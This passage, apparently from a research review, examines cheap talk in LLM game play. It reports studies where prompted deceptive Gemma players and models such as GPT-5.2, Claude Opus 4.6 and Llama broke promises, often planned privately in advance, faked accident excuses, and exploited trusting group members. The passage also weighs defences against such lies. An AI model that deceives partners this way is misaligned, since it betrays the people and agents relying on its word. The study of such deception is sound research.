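The same trembles would weaken the link between a player's choice and its partner's response. In the earlier example of plain self-play training, cooperation had the higher return only if defecting lowered the partner's chance of cooperating by at least about 48 percentage points. If the program reverses 10% of moves, the partner's intended response has to differ by about 60 points. Misreading 10% of moves raises the requirement by the same amount. Adding errors too early might therefore hasten the collapse into defection, but adding them once reciprocity is established could teach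 recovery with less risk.

Training could also make a player more lenient than is safe if its partner never learns to exploit forgiveness. A partner trained to maximise its own points would gain by alternating between defection and cooperation if the player forgave too often. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, this would happen above a forgiveness rate of about 26%.

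## Promises, excuses and lies between players

Forgiving a defection is risky because a player can't tell whether the partner meant it. If players can send messages, the partner can say that the defection was an accident. It can also make a promise about its next move, or falsely claim that a deliberate defection was a mistake.

Game theorists call messages of this kind cheap talk because they bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk should make no difference to players who care only about points. Both would promise to cooperate whatever they planned to do, so the promise would carry no information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this outcome, in which players ignore uninformative messages, as a babbling equilibrium.

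Talk can matter more in a repeated game. When mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, a promise can help the players settle on cooperation. When moves sometimes go wrong, an honest explanation can stop one accident from starting a cycle of retaliation.

### Copying words instead of moves

Suppose that 10% of moves are trembles, and compare two versions of tit-for-tat. One copies the partner's last recorded move, and the other copies the move that the partner says it intended. With the standard payoffs, these are the average points per round in a long match:

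| What the player copies | With an honest copy of itself | Against a defector who always claims an accident |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded move | 2.25 each | 1.20, defector 1.60 |
| The move the partner says it intended | 2.89 each | 0.41, defector 4.41 |

Two honest players who trust each other's words do as well as possible at this error rate. A trusting player does very badly against a liar, because it follows tit-for-tat perfectly but copies whatever move its partner claims to have made. An experiment that measures only how a model responds to recorded moves would miss this weakness.

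### Honest and deceptive versions of Gemma

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had copies of Gemma 3 12B play thirty-round matches with 10% trembles. Each player had one of three personas. The neutral player tried to maximise its payoff. The benevolent player cared about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend its score. The deceptive player was self-interested, and its prompt allowed it to mislead its opponent. Each pairing played fifteen matches with messages and fifteen without.

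A player chose its move, then wrote one sentence, which its opponent read before the next round. The message could explain that move or propose what to do next, but it could not announce the move in advance.

Messages made neutral players more forgiving. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 9% of the time in silence and 22% of the time with messages. Even at the higher rate, two players who decided independently would return in the same round only about 5% of the time, so a message can help by bringing both back at once. In one match, both players had defected for two rounds when one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round. In a silent match between the same personas, the players kept retaliating in different rounds until both defected permanently.

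Benevolent players never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral players broke 1.1% of theirs, and deceptive players broke 84%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured, in bits, how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move. One bit would remove all uncertainty about a choice between two equally likely moves. Messages from benevolent and neutral players reduced uncertainty by about 0.5 bits, and those from deceptive players by 0.02 bits.

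Honest talk did not make Gemma very cooperative. Benevolent players intended to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and only 33% with them. Two neutral players with messages averaged 2.33 points, below the 2.89 that steady cooperators would earn.

A classifier trained on the wording of the deceptive players' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling deliberate defections from accidental ones. A second classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, separated them perfectly. But it used activity from the point where the model outputs its move, so it may have detected the choice between C and D rather than an intention to deceive. The comparison also included only 25 cases in which the player had meant to cooperate.

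### Why deceivers lose ground between two players

The next table gives the average points per round that each persona earned with messages:

| Player | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive player scored slightly more than its neutral opponent, 1.69 to 1.55, but a neutral player in its place would have scored 2.33. The opponent sees each defection in the record and can stop cooperating, so any gain from a false promise is short-lived.

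The researchers then simulated populations in which higher-scoring personas became more common, repeating the simulation on resampled match results. With messages, deceptive personas died out, and a wholly benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples. Without messages, a wholly deceptive population was stable in 26%. Messages raised payoffs between honest players, but deceptive players almost always defected with or without them.

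These players were deceptive because their prompt invited deception, so the matches measure what lying achieves but not how often Gemma would lie without that invitation.

### Why one deceiver gains in a group of four

The same researchers had Gemma play a public goods game in which four players share a supply of apples. Each round, a player either harvests or cleans. Harvesters divide the apples equally, and cleaners get nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. With fewer than two, the waste builds up and the apples eventually run out. Every player can read all the messages.

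The table shows average payoffs per round when one player differs from the other three:

| Group | In silence: lone player | In silence: each of the others | With messages: lone player | With messages: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |
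| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 2.07 |

Messages nearly doubled the payoff of a deceiver among benevolent players and reduced each other player's payoff by about a third. The group's total payoff rose from 10.2 to 11.3 because the deceiver gained more than the others lost.

Deceivers said they would clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, while honest players almost never said this when they harvested. The other three players cleaned 62% to 63% of the time without messages and 71% to 78% with them, which raised their average from about 1.9 cleaners a round to between 2.1 and 2.3. The honest players went from just too few cleaners to just enough, so the deceiver could harvest without waste building up.

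Tirapongprasert and colleagues partly blame the anonymity of a group, but the prompt listed every player's past choices under that player's label, so the others could see who rarely cleaned. They could not punish that player alone. In a two-player game, defecting in retaliation hurts only the liar, but in this game, a player who stops cleaning reduces the harvest for the whole group. Letting players fine or exclude one member might solve the problem, but the game did not include that option.

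Honest messages also lowered earnings when one neutral player was grouped with three benevolent ones. The neutral player earned much less than without messages, and the group's total fell from 9.2 to 8.7, because the players cleaned more than they needed to and left apples unpicked.

### How often stronger models break promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and then let them move privately in one-round games. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. However, the models had not chosen the promises themselves, and the researchers tested every possible combination, including some promises that a player could break to its own benefit without harming the group.

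In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own announcements about their moves. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, with twenty matches of ten rounds in each condition. In every round, each player privately wrote down the move it intended and what it would announce. The players then made their announcements in turn, read all of them and chose their moves. Afterwards, they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness.

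These are the shares of announcements that players broke when all five were the same model:

| Game | The choice | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Order a cheap or expensive dish when the bill is split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch up to five fish from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
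| Volunteer's dilemma | Give up a small gain to prevent a large loss | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | Put up to five tokens into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | Choose a costly effort when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was generally honest or dishonest. Llama broke 10% of its announcements in one game and almost all of them in two others.

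Where players broke promises most often, they had planned more than 90% of the breaches in advance, writing privately that they would announce one move and make another. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises and seems to have switched moves after reading the announcements. A written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, but here it usually predicted the move.

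Players can break a promise without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT and Llama players broke promises at nearly identical rates. GPT players announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 points, while Llama players did the reverse and earned 2.99.

Players can also keep their promises without cooperating. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude broke at least 97% of their announcements in the first round, but in the last round GPT broke only 5% and Claude 8%. The payoffs imply that by then Claude players were contributing about two tokens each and GPT players almost none, so GPT was mostly being honest about not cooperating.

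### Lasting payoff gaps in mixed groups

Shi and colleagues then placed one model among four copies of another. The gaps were most harmful in the diner's dilemma. The first figure in each cell is from matches where the lone model announced first, and the second is from matches where it announced last.

| Lone player | Other four | Lone player's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
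| Llama | GPT | 0.82 / 0.23 | 2.37 / 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 / −0.10 | 2.62 / 2.67 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 / 6.31 | 2.60 / 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 / 5.54 | 1.95 / 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. When the others announce that they will order the cheap dish, Llama orders it too, and then helps to pay for the expensive dishes they actually order. Announcing last, after all the others, did not protect Llama.

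The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Llama played this game with copies of itself, it broke nearly all its announcements. It ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. When a lone Llama announced first in a group with Claude, its moves matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's moves matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time.

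Llama may have tended to order the cheap dish and been slow to stop. If the other four players always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that a lone Llama announcing first ordered the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT and half with Claude. The players saw all the orders after each round, so Llama's losses could come from responding too little to past orders as much as from misplaced trust in the announcements. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing Llama the same past orders with different announcements.

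A player can earn more than the others without exploiting them. In the El Farol bar game, a lone Claude that announced last earned 8.55 points, while each Llama earned 0.04. But Llamas playing among themselves almost always stayed at home and earned about zero, so Claude's visits to the empty bar did not lower their payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, by contrast, replacing one Llama with Claude cut the others' payoff from 2.99 to under 2.

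### What people gain and lose by believing excuses

Neither study tested a defence against lies, but an experiment with people came close to doing so. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), 312 participants played prisoner's dilemmas in which one move in eight came out wrong and each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. About half of the participants also sent a message with every move, stating which move they had intended.

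When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost, messages raised cooperation from 33% to 44%. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, cooperation was 25% without messages and 21% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The published version, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), concludes that messages reduce cooperation when the returns are low.

In the game with the higher return, 78% of messages were honest. But when a player defected and claimed to have meant to cooperate, the claim was true only 24% of the time. Accidental defections are rare, so most of these claims can come from a minority of players who lie.

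People's response to an excuse depended on the partner's record. In the same game, when a partner defected and gave an excuse, people cooperated 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated in the previous round, but only 16% if the partner had also defected in that round and given the same excuse. When a partner who had cooperated in the previous round admitted that a defection was deliberate, people cooperated 32% of the time. A first excuse therefore raised cooperation by about 20 percentage points compared with an admission, but repeating the excuse reduced cooperation.

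Liars still earned fairly high scores. Participants who came closest to always defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 0.99 points a round, compared with 0.79 for those who defected and admitted it. The most successful participants earned 1.14 by punishing only after two consecutive rounds with a defection in word or deed. But when Arechar and colleagues simulated matches between the estimated strategies, the liars earned more than these reciprocators, so it is uncertain which strategy is more profitable.

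Some participants always opened with honest cooperation. When their partner opened with a defection and an excuse, these participants earned 0.18 points a round less than most others if the excuse was false, and 0.30 more if it was true. At those rates, trust breaks even when about 38% of excuses are true. In these matches, 20 of the 53 excuses were true, which is also about 38%.

### Four defences and their costs

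A selfish partner can attach an excuse to every defection without reducing its payoff. The share of excuses that a player accepts therefore works like the forgiveness rate in generous tit-for-tat, and with the standard payoffs it should not exceed one third in a long match. A player can do better only by basing acceptance on something a liar can't easily fake, such as the partner's record. The following table compares four rules. Its figures for a liar's gain assume no trembles, and its figures for an honest partner's loss assume a 10% tremble rate.

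| Rule | What a liar can gain | What honest players lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only the record | Nothing from lying | Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points instead of 2.89 |
| Ignore words after the first broken promise | One free defection | An honest partner loses its credibility within thirty rounds 96% of the time |
| Accept an excuse unless the partner also defected in the round before | 4 points a round by defecting every other round | The player rejects about one honest excuse in ten |
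| Accept an excuse only if the partner cooperates through one retaliation | Nothing if another round is likely enough | Each accident costs an extra round of one-sided defection |

Trembles (random errors in carrying out a move) make honest players break promises too, so a player who ignores a partner's words after one broken promise will sometimes ignore an honest partner. Waiting for two broken promises in a row is much fairer, since an honest partner has just under a one-in-four chance of breaking two in a row within thirty rounds. But a liar can stay under that limit by breaking every other promise, which leaves the player only 1.5 points a round.

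A player could also use the known error rate to limit how many excuses it accepts. If it accepts one every ten rounds, a liar can average 3.2 points per round and leave the player with 2.7, a small loss that continues throughout the game. An honest partner would need more than one excuse in about 26% of ten-round stretches.

The last rule in the table resembles the repair in Murase and Baek's strategy, where the player at fault cooperates while the other defects. A deliberate defector who accepts this retaliation earns 5 points over two rounds instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, so defecting brings no gain as long as the chance of another round is at least 2/3. A player who makes an excuse therefore has to back it with a move that gives up points. Messages can still help the players agree on who should make the repair, especially after a misread move, when each player's record shows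 the other at fault.

All four rules rely on withholding cooperation from one partner, so they would not stop the deceiver in the apple game, where the honest players can't withhold cleaning from just one player.

### Whether training with messages helps

There is little direct evidence on promises, excuses and lies between language-model players. In prompted models, messages can have large effects when the players' interests align. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player stag hunt. Cooperating is the best move in this game if the others cooperate, so a player who promises to cooperate and is believed has no reason to break the promise. In the same study, practice that emphasised games where defection is the equilibrium left agents too pessimistic to cooperate in later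 games where cooperating would have earned them more.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that messages before play mostly made four small open models stick more closely to their existing way of playing, which can mean persistent defection as well as persistent cooperation. The effect of a message also depended on how the partner had recently behaved.

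The most relevant evidence on training comes from Trust-and-Split, the game with private hands and messages in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. After plain training, players were honest but greedy, so honesty did not lead to cooperation. With Advantage Alignment, players in six of eight runs claimed nearly all the coins when they held the winning hand and almost none when they held the losing one. New learners trained against Advantage Alignment players did not learn to exploit them, unlike the learner that misled GPT-OSS-120B about the game's rules.

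This resistance may not extend to false excuses. In Trust-and-Split, players can check any claim about a hand at the end of the round, but they can't verify a claim to have defected by accident. The training also included no trembles, which would have made such a claim plausible. Piche and colleagues did not train players on the same game without messages, so their results can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the training method. To measure how messages affect resistance to false excuses, researchers would have to add trembles, train one group of players with messages and another without, and test both against partners who lie about their mistakes.
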